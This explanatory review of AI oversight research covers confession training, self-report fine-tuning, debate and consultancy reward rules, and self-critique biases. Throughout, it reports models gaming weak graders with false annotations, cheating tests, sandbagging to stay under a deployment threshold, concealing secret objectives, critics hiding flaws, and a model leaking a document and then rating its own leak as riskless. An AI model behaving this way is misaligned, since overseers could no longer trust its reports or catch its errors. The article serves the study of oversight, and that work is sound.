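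In one case, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, and these labels fooled a weak grader even though some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model acknowledged that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words and marked the instruction as not followed.

The confession grader has no record of what the model did, so the model might deceive it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, cheating is the better strategy for the answer. Suppose the model could also trick the confession grader 50% of the time by denying that it cheated. Admitting it would still earn more reward if the grader could verify an honest admission more than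 50% of the time, which seems likely because the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests. As with the argument for critics, this works only when the evidence is easy to produce. If the cheating were so subtle that the grader accepted an honest admission only 40% of the time, denial would earn more reward.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a model on the word-count task with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The judge graded both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to fool it with false annotations, the judge became worse at noticing answers that broke the rules, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The task suits confessions because even a weak judge has a good chance of counting the words correctly once the confession identifies a particular sentence.

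### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and broken instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is easy to misread as the share of misbehaviour that goes unreported. As OpenAI defines it, the figure is

P(misbehaves) × P(does not confess, given that it misbehaved).

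If the model misbehaves in half of all cases, an overall rate of 4.4% unreported misbehavior means it fails to report about 9% of its violations. If it misbehaves in a fifth of cases, it fails to report 22%. Reporting also varies between tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model reported nearly 90% of its violations in some hacking tests, which is good but below its near-perfect reporting on word counts.

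Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. They gave a separate judge model a definition of bad behaviour for each test and used it to classify how each confession dealt with that behaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made its confession much more likely to identify the bad behaviour as the reason the model had failed an objective, where previously the confession might only have expressed uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions rarely reported bad behaviour in those cases even before training.

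One test, on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), seemed to go the other way. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After the training, the judge more often found that it had not fully confessed. Barak and colleagues read these cases and found that the model mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but the cases still matter for oversight, because an overseer would respond very differently to a model that got questions wrong and one that got them wrong in order to be deployed.

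Most of the failures had a more innocent cause, either ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. Undetected mistakes seriously limit confessions as a form of self-critique. A model that wrongly concludes that its loop reaches the end of the list will honestly report that `is_sorted` is correct. Confessions address only the faults a model has detected, so an overseer still needs a critic that can find the others.

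A confessing model can also raise false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, including hallucinating citations and promoting themselves. For four of these traits, Llama-3.3-70B admitted to the trait on seven or eight of the 40 relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since language models can hallucinate citations without being trained to. But the difference between models suggests that an overseer has to measure how readily each one confesses before relying on its admissions.

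### Confessions and the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It often reveals how a model arrived at an answer, whereas a confession covers whether the answer complied. Barak and colleagues see the two as complementary. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they might remain useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read. But a confession follows a fixed structure and may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought can reveal such a problem because the model uses it to work through the task.

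They also ran an early comparison of how well a monitor can detect properties of a model's behaviour when given the confession, the chain of thought or both. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some the confession improved the result. Confessions are designed to report wrongdoing, but some of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which is not necessarily wrongdoing, so a comparison on cheating would be fairer to them.

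The grader needs no verified record of the model's conduct, so developers can add confession training to any of their ordinary training tasks. Barak and colleagues value this because it keeps the model from learning to confess only in situations that look like safety tests, and because honesty training can grow along with the rest of training.

However, even when the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the same weights produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training the confession could in theory make the model worse at its main task. Its method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the reporter cannot change the answers.

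### Self-report fine-tuning

OpenAI's tests mostly gave the model no reason to lie in its confession. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) did give models such a reason in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts, half with a true answer and half with a false one. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training therefore taught the model both to give some false answers and to admit them.

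The researchers then gave the model long tasks, with a system prompt that set an objective and told the model to keep it confidential. In one task, the model acted as a travel agent and had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

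They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of secret objectives that the model admits to having):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed as much when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use. Its answers also depended on how the questions were worded, and it was less willing to admit that its behaviour could cause harm than that it had hidden goals.

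Li and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why such simple training had such a broad effect. In the first, they placed the false answers in the conversation and trained the model only to admit that they were false, not to produce them. The model then revealed no details in any task, and detection fell sharply on two of them, so the effect depended on the model admitting to its own errors. In the second, they used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training it to call these answers false, which they were, mostly removed the effect, while training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, largely restored it. The model was learning to report what it believed, so its self-reports will be wrong when its beliefs are wrong.

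The results also offer some support for the idea that a model is well placed to report on its own work. When the fine-tuned model answered questions about tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had carried out, detection got slightly worse, the model revealed fewer details, and the cover story became effective. The fine-tuned model still did far better than ordinary GPT-4.1.

However, the secret objective was in the system prompt, so the model could confess by repeating part of its prompt. An objective learned in training may be much harder for a model to put into words. Confessing also meant disobeying the instruction to keep the secret, and the fine-tuning made the model less obedient in general. When system and user instructions conflicted, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the confessions, but they recommend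 tests in which being honest doesn't require disobedience. The training also didn't stop the model from pursuing its secret objectives, and it achieved them about as often as before.

### Whether training makes models more honest

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has run similar experiments, distinguishes two ways this kind of training might work. It might correct a model that would otherwise have lied, or it might create a special channel, such as the confession report, where the model tells the truth even if it would lie elsewhere.

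He thinks there is good evidence for the first. His group's training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models that had been trained to lie. But he argues that the training works only if it covers situations where the model would have lied. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on admissions alone had little effect, since GPT-4.1 already answered those follow-up questions honestly.

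The evidence for a special channel is weaker. His group tried several ways of getting a model to treat a marked block of text as reserved for the truth. None did better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. He remains optimistic about the idea, partly because models often reveal things in their chain of thought that they leave out of their answers.

Marks also doubts that OpenAI's training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The model already confessed fairly well without it, and the OpenAI researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failures from before the training, so there may have been little dishonesty to correct. He suspects that the training mainly made the reports more thorough.

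The OpenAI researchers replied that the judge in their tests used different instructions from the grader in training, so the model was probably not just learning the grader's preferences. They acknowledged that the grader tended to favour longer confessions, which give a judge more sentences to interpret as an admission. They also acknowledged that false alarms rose slightly on some tests. A more thorough self-critique is useful to an overseer even if the model is no more honest than before, but it offers less reassurance about a model that has something to hide.

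In the word-count experiment, the confessions improved as the cheating increased, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, so it does not show whether the training caused the improvement. The researchers expected that the confessions would have been less accurate without the training. Marks thought they might have improved anyway, because he had not seen models become more likely to hide their cheating as they learned to cheat. He wants a test in which the model lies in its confessions before the training starts, whereas the OpenAI researchers are more interested in scaling up the training until its effect is clear.

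## Critics with an assigned side and critics free to agree

The critic can be a separate model or the answerer itself. In either case, the protocol can assign the critic to argue against the answer and reward it for winning. Supporters expect this to reveal the truth because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Alternatively, the protocol can leave the critic free to agree, so that it never has to invent a flaw in a correct answer.

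Who picks the critic's side and what reward the critic gets for agreeing are separate design choices, though they are easy to confuse. Some protocols allow a critic to agree but give it no incentive to do so.

### The argument for paid opposition

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to play a zero-sum game. Both models see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

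One of their examples is counting the primes in a range too large for the judge to go through. As a small case, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100. There are 25, and she has wrongly included 91. Alice must give a count for each half of the range, so she says 15 for the numbers below 50 and 11 for the rest. Bob replies that the second count is wrong. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After at most seven splits they reach 91, and Bob wins because 91 is 7 × 13. The judge only has to check a few additions and whether 91 is prime.

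If Alice had given the true count, Bob could still have challenged it, but he would have lost at the last step. Opposing a correct answer therefore does no harm as long as the judge can check that step. If the judge can't, Bob may win with a false objection.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, this kind of argument between perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) bases the rewards on the probability p that the judge accepts a claim. The claim's defender receives p and the opponent receives 1 − p. When the paper's protocol works for a type of problem, the defender of a true claim has a strategy that secures at least a fixed reward, whatever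 the opponent does.

In the original game, Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue for, even if they chose the same answer, so neither was forced to lie. They hoped training would lead both players to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. A player who changed its answer mid-debate would lose, because the change would concede that the other player's objection was sound.

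"AI safety via debate" assigned sides only in its experiments, to test whether the honest player would win. In one experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to name its digit in advance, which is a good reason to make debaters keep to their positions.

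Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but thought this would make the game worse. Developers have no independent test of honesty, so the players could collude by making false statements that agree with each other.

### The argument for a free stance

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako objected that assigning sides trains models to argue deliberately for wrong positions. In their protocols, each participant chooses its own position, and the judge can decide that both were right or both were wrong.

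Assigning sides also causes a practical problem, because some models argue poorly for wrong answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience tried to work out which of two outputs a function would produce, while models argued for the right or the wrong one. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4T and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. If models argue poorly for wrong answers, such experiments make judges seem more accurate than they are.

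The most developed argument for free choice concerns consultancy, where there is no opponent. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that developers can let a model choose its side even if it may be scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Developers ask the model to pick an answer and justify it. A less expert judge then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the model's reward. If the case for the correct answer is usually more convincing, training pushes even a scheming model towards choosing it. After training, developers use whichever answer the model picks.

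Roger argues that letting a model choose which side to argue can even beat debate when judges are erratic. In a made-up example, judges give the true case an average of 55 points out of 100 and the false case 50, but individual ratings vary unpredictably by 30 points. In a single debate, the false case will often win by luck. A consultant that knows only the averages will always do best by arguing for the truth. Free choice also lets a model work through a long calculation before it commits to an answer, which is risky for a model that already has a side to defend.

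However, this example assumes that a case is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one. A commenter on the post points out that a model can write plausible cases both for and against √3 being rational. A judge who sees only one case might accept it, whichever it is, while a judge in a debate can compare the two. If the false case is more convincing, a scheming consultant can choose it every time, whereas a consultant assigned a random side argues for the truth half the time. Roger replies that if developers knew arguments were this misleading, they would do better to toss a coin than to consult a model. He accepts that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models.

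### The protocols side by side

Kenton and colleagues introduced an intermediate format called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, picks the answer it prefers, and the other is assigned the opposite one. The proposer-critic protocol goes further by letting the critic agree, although the critic must keep its stance in any later rounds.

| Protocol | Who chooses the sides | Can anyone switch? | Who gains |
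|---|---|---|---|
| Debate as first proposed | Each debater, and both may choose the same answer | Switching loses the debate | The debater the judge prefers |
| Assigned-side debate | The experimenter gives the debaters opposite answers | No | The debater whose answer the judge picks |
| Assigned-side consultancy | The experimenter, with a 50% chance of the correct answer | No | The consultant, if the judge picks its answer |
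| Open consultancy | The consultant | Only before it commits to an answer | The consultant, more so the likelier the judge thinks its answer is |
| Open debate | The protagonist, and the other debater gets the opposite answer | No | The debater whose answer the judge picks |
| Proposer-critic | The answerer writes an answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees | No | Either, both or neither, depending on the reward rule |

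The last column describes the incentives each protocol would create in training. In most experiments so far, language models have only received the rules in a prompt, so the results show how well models play these roles when asked, not how the rewards would change them.

### Hidden texts and visible problems

The best early results for debate came from a task in which the judge lacked information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool confirmed which quotes were genuine.

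Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. The consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 50%, only slightly below the model judges' 54%. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy.

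These results strongly support opposition, but they depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way of knowing. An opponent is especially useful when it can show the judge a passage the other side left out, but in a review of code or a proof, the judge usually has the whole text already.

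Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate both on tasks where only the debaters could read an article and on tasks where the judge saw everything they saw. On the hidden-article tasks, debate again helped all but the weakest judge, compared with answering alone, although judges who could read the article did best. On the other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It hurt the weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. Assigned-side consultancy was the only alternative that debate beat throughout.

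They then compared the two open formats, where the advocate (the consultant or protagonist) argued for the answer it would have chosen. The advocate was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions and 84% of those where the judge saw everything. In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the advocate was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the advocate was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

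Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose the advocate is right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 55% of the wrong ones. (The judge's figures are made up for illustration.) The overall accuracies are

0.84 × 95% + 0.16 × 20% = 83.0% for consultancy,

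0.84 × 85% + 0.16 × 55% = 80.2% for debate.

Consultancy scores higher than debate, but the judge endorses a wrong answer in 12.8% of cases, compared with 7.2% in debate. A judge who accepted every answer the advocate argued for would score higher than both, at 84%, but would be useless for overseeing the advocate.

In a comment on *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had worked on the assigned-side experiments gave much the same reason for using random sides. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, so the score is a poor measure of how much the judge learned from the argument. Random sides start the judge at even odds, which makes it easier to measure what the argument adds. The commenter didn't recommend random sides for answering questions in practice.

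But assigning sides at random also changes which errors the judge faces. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse with wrong consultants that had chosen their side than with wrong consultants that had been assigned one. They suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong when it chooses its own side are harder than average. A model with an assigned side often has to defend a wrong answer to an easy question, and the judge may recognize the error without much help. Oversight also has to catch the model's real mistakes on hard questions, and tests with assigned sides somewhat overstate how well judges do that.

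To save computation, Kenton and colleagues drew the open results from the assigned-side experiments, using only cases in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. These results therefore show how judges respond to a model's real errors, but not how a model would choose its side if its goal were to win. The second debater also had to oppose the protagonist even when the protagonist was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely in future work.

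### What a critic earns by agreeing

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an early design in which two models each proposed an answer. The researchers abandoned it because each model was judged only on its own answer and had no incentive to engage with the other. A critic that is free to agree could have a similar problem, since agreeing takes less work than looking for a flaw.

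In the comments, they set out a reward rule for training that might prevent this. If the critic disagrees, one side gains and the other loses. If it agrees, both get nothing when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong. They call this a mixed-sum game.

The table compares this with a zero-sum rule that rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects the answer. For simplicity, each gain or loss is one point, and an answer counts as wrong if the judge rejects it.

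| Critic | Judge | Zero-sum rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | Rejects the answer | Answerer −1, critic +1 | Answerer −1, critic +1 |
| Disagrees | Accepts the answer | Answerer +1, critic −1 | Answerer +1, critic −1 |
| Agrees | Rejects the answer | Answerer −1, critic +1 | Both −1 |
| Agrees | Accepts the answer | Answerer +1, critic −1 | Both 0 |

The rules differ only when the critic agrees. Let d be the probability that the judge rejects the answer after the critic disagrees, and let a be the probability that the judge rejects it after the critic agrees. Under the zero-sum rule, the critic expects 2d − 1 points from disagreeing and 2a − 1 from agreeing. It should disagree whenever d is greater than a, which will nearly always be true.

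The zero-sum rule therefore discourages honest agreement as well as lazy agreement. Suppose an answer is correct, and the judge would reject it 20% of the time if the critic made up a flaw and 5% of the time if the critic agreed. Under the zero-sum rule, the critic averages −0.6 points for making up a flaw and −0.9 for agreeing. Under the mixed rule, making up a flaw still averages −0.6, but agreeing averages −0.05, so the critic scores higher by telling the truth.

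The mixed rule has a weakness when the answer is wrong. Agreeing earns −a, so the critic should agree if −a is greater than 2d − 1, or equivalently if

d < (1 − a) / 2.

If the judge rejects 10% of wrong answers when nobody objects, the threshold is 45%. A critic that has found a real flaw but expects only a 40% chance of convincing the judge earns −0.2 by reporting it and −0.1 by keeping quiet. The zero-sum rule would still give it a higher score for reporting the flaw. The mixed rule thus encourages critics to hide flaws from the judges who most need a critic because they are bad at recognising flaws themselves.

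A critic might also agree without reading the answer. If 30% of answers are wrong, and the judge never rejects a correct answer but catches 10% of the wrong ones even when the critic agrees, always agreeing loses an average of 0.03 points per answer. A careful critic that objects only to wrong answers, and always convinces the judge, earns 0.3. Careful reading becomes less worthwhile as the answerer improves. When only 2% of answers are wrong, the careful critic earns 0.02 points per answer, and would lose nearly all of that by raising false alarms on 2% of the correct answers. Agreeing with everything would then earn almost as much.

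Developers could penalize lazy agreement more heavily by using an answer key to decide when both models were wrong. If 30% of answers were wrong, a critic that lazily agreed would then lose 0.3 points per answer instead of 0.03. But developers have an answer key only for tasks where they could mark the answers without a critic. They could train the critic on those tasks and hope that its behavior carries over to others.

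The mixed rule avoids the bonus for joint honesty that Irving and colleagues rejected. The two rewards never add up to more than zero, so the models can't increase their combined reward by hiding an error together. However, the answerer gets nothing for a correct answer that the critic accepts, and gains a point if the critic raises a mistaken objection that the judge dismisses. An answerer trained only on this reward might learn to write correct answers that look wrong.

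### Whether a free critic still makes a debate

Julian Michael, who led earlier experiments on debate, commented on Elasky and colleagues' post that their protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", which is a model that marks answers with the help of extra structure developers build around it. On this view, the critic is just one step in marking, and good results show only that adding this step improves it. Michael thinks research on scalable oversight needs to test the adversarial setting.

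Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol is not adversarial and described it as a collaborative form of debate. They want to train models under both the mixed rule and the zero-sum rule, but warn that this may be expensive. In their experiments so far, a critic free to agree often helped the judge, but none of the models had been trained on the judge's verdicts.

Michael is right that this leaves the hardest case untested, but the protocol is non-adversarial because the critic had no reward for either catching errors or hiding them, not because it was free to agree. The players in the original debate game could also give the same answer, but they would still have competed for a single win, so each would have had a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The critic in the new experiments only had a prompt asking it to assess the answer. This is a reasonable test of whether a well-meaning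 critic helps with honest mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about a critic that would benefit from letting a bad answer through.

Assigning the critic to oppose the answer wouldn't guarantee real opposition either. Roger notes that scheming debaters could argue badly when assigned to oppose the answer they favour, so that it wins. Training should eventually correct this, but possibly too late if a few bad decisions could do serious harm. Training can also reinforce good arguments only if the models make them, so models that never do could avoid being corrected.

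### An experiment that would decide between the views

The disagreement is mostly about how rewards would change the models, so settling it requires training them. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it choose its side, to see whether it would learn to argue for answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to defend. He also suggested a stricter version with a small extra reward for bad answers. If the consultant still argued for the truth, the incentive to be honest would have to outweigh the bonus, and researchers could be more confident that the result wasn't luck.

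A similar experiment could train three copies of the same critic. The first would oppose every answer, the second would choose its stance under the zero-sum rule, and the third would choose its stance under the mixed rule. All three would work with the same answerer, judge and problems. Researchers would need an answer key, hidden from the judge, to count the wrong answers the judge accepts and the correct ones it rejects. Comparing the first two critics would show whether the freedom to agree matters when the rewards stay the same, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the reward rule.

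Some of the answers should contain planted flaws that the critic earns a small reward for ignoring, as in Roger's stricter test. The researchers should also repeat the training with weaker judges, because a critic under the mixed rule has more reason to keep quiet when the judge often fails to recognise valid objections. If that critic kept reporting the planted flaws and raised fewer false alarms than the other two, there would be little reason to reward critics for opposition. If it agreed with more wrong answers as the judge got weaker, while the critics rewarded for opposition kept exposing the errors, their extra false alarms would probably be worth accepting.

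## Whether a model judges its own work as it judges others'

Self-critique requires a model to find the flaws in its own answer that it would find in someone else's. Sceptics think models often fail to do this. Luo and colleagues found that self-critique was especially hard for models, and that critics were less accurate on questions where the models were unsure of the answer, which are the questions that most need checking.

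A model can miss its own flaw for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge to recognise the flaw, in which case it would miss it in anyone's answer. Or it may have the knowledge but judge its own work more leniently. A better-informed critic could help with the first problem, while the second might disappear if the same model judged the answer in a different setting. Most early experiments could not tell the two apart, because they measured only whether answers improved.

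### Early results on self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, then review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, the researchers checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the process as soon as it was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

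| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds alone | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column is weak evidence about self-critique. The answer key prevents right answers from being changed to wrong ones, so even random new guesses would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. Without the key, every model did worse after review than before. The researchers tried several wordings of the review request on two further models, and none produced a gain.

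A fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the model is blind to its errors, though. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its first answers right, repairs a share ρ of the wrong ones and breaks a share δ of the right ones. Reviewing helps only if

(1 − *a*) × ρ > *a* × δ.

GPT-4 answered 95.5% of school maths problems correctly, so revising its answers could raise its score only if it was more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. The more accurate a model is before revision, the higher this ratio must be.

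*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines why other studies reported success with self-correction. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the correct answers in some of their experiments. Other studies started from needlessly poor first answers. On some tasks, Self-Refine gave the model faulty instructions for its first attempt and proper ones for the review. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions for one of these tasks into the first request, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues make a similar criticism of Constitutional AI, which did not instruct the first model to avoid harmful content.

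They concluded that no major study up to May 2024 had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually suited to it, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models revised their answers well when they received reliable feedback, so the weak step was the critique. But neither paper compared how a model judges its own errors with how it judges the same errors in someone else's answer, so we can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge to spot their errors or were lenient toward their own work.

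### What training has changed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) started with a model that was bad at correcting its own work. On its second attempt at a set of maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

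Training the model to imitate recorded corrections helped little. It got better at fixing the original model's recorded mistakes but worse at fixing the mistakes it made after training. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Ordinary rewards tend to produce a model that gives its best answer first and then barely changes it. To prevent this, they first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and then added a bonus for improving on the first attempt. After this training, self-correction raised the model's score by about 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points.

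Current reasoning models learn to check their work in long chains of thought, but the checks they make after reaching an answer seldom change it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight such models did on maths problems after first reaching a possible answer. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. The checks took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

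These figures somewhat understate how well the checks work, because only wrong answers can be corrected. If 80% of first answers are right, a net gain of 3 percentage points is equivalent to fixing 15% of the errors. Still, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

The timing of a check seems to matter. In *FoE* (2026), 67.1% of reasoning models' attempted corrections during their first solution were genuine. In later solutions, the models mostly either changed the wording and kept the same faulty logic or refused to correct the error.

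Training can make later checks more useful, as *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found with models that answer questions about videos. Rewarding only the final answer turned reflection from a net loss into a net gain, but first answers did not improve. The reason is visible in the formula for final accuracy, which is

*a* × (1 − δ) + (1 − *a*) × ρ = ρ + *a* × (1 − ρ − δ).

If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones, getting another 10% of questions right on the first try adds only 6 points to its final score. As the model gets better at correcting mistakes, training puts less pressure on it to avoid them.

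Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can learn to assess its own work strictly. When their proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. The researchers then based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. Under this rule, a worthless proof earns the model 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

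After training, the researchers let the model use its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs. The proofs it chose were significantly better than average, according to the checker. Developers may have no comparable checker for an essay or a research plan.

### The same error in two places

To separate ignorance from leniency, researchers can hold the error fixed and change only who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with errors ranging from 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in long solutions. In one condition, Tsui placed the error in the user's message. In the other, Tsui inserted the same error into the model's own reply and let the model continue. The self-correction blind spot is

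1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

For instance, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

These models could evidently correct many of the errors that they leave uncorrected in their own replies. Tsui traces this failure to the training data. Most examples in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contain no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", whereas the typical example in two reasoning datasets contains 30 to 170 of them. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without training. Reasoning models had small or negative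 blind spots on average, although one small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had a blind spot of 49% on the easiest questions.

The 64.5% probably overstates the problem for self-critique. A critique protocol always asks the model to check the work, but Tsui didn't ask when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding "Wait" may work partly because it resembles such a request. Tsui also planted the errors, and the effect was much smaller for errors that models had really made. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these even when Tsui presented them as somebody else's. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, since they may have missed others for different reasons.

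### Self-attribution bias

A critique protocol asks the model for a verdict, and Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether that verdict depends on where the work appears. They asked ten models to rate code and other actions in three ways:

- In a fresh context, the action appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
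- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the second and third formats than in the first. The action is the same in all three formats, so its quality or style can't explain the difference.

One task used real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The models wrote code changes (patches) and rated how likely these were to be correct, and the researchers ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. They measured discriminability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one (0.5 is chance). AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so a stricter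 pass mark wouldn't fully correct the problem.

In another task, the researchers hid comments in the code that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe programming. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed these comments and written insecure code, then asked it whether to approve the patch. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely. Because of how the cases were selected, this isn't an estimate for ordinary code, but review matters most when the author has made a mistake like this.

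The researchers also tested actions on a computer, such as handling suspicious emails. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Merely telling a model that it had written something had little effect. In a fresh context, a patch's average rating typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its score stayed at 0.99 even when the researchers presented them as its own replies. Developers who test a self-reviewer on a fixed set of other models'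 work could therefore miss the bias. However, the computer tasks showed some bias even for actions the model had not produced.

Longer reasoning did not consistently help, which seems to conflict with Tsui's results for reasoning models. But Tsui's models could correct an error while they were still working out an answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues' models rated finished work. *FoE* found a similar difference between corrections made during the first solution and those made after it. Reasoning training may teach models to correct themselves while they work without making them stricter about finished work.

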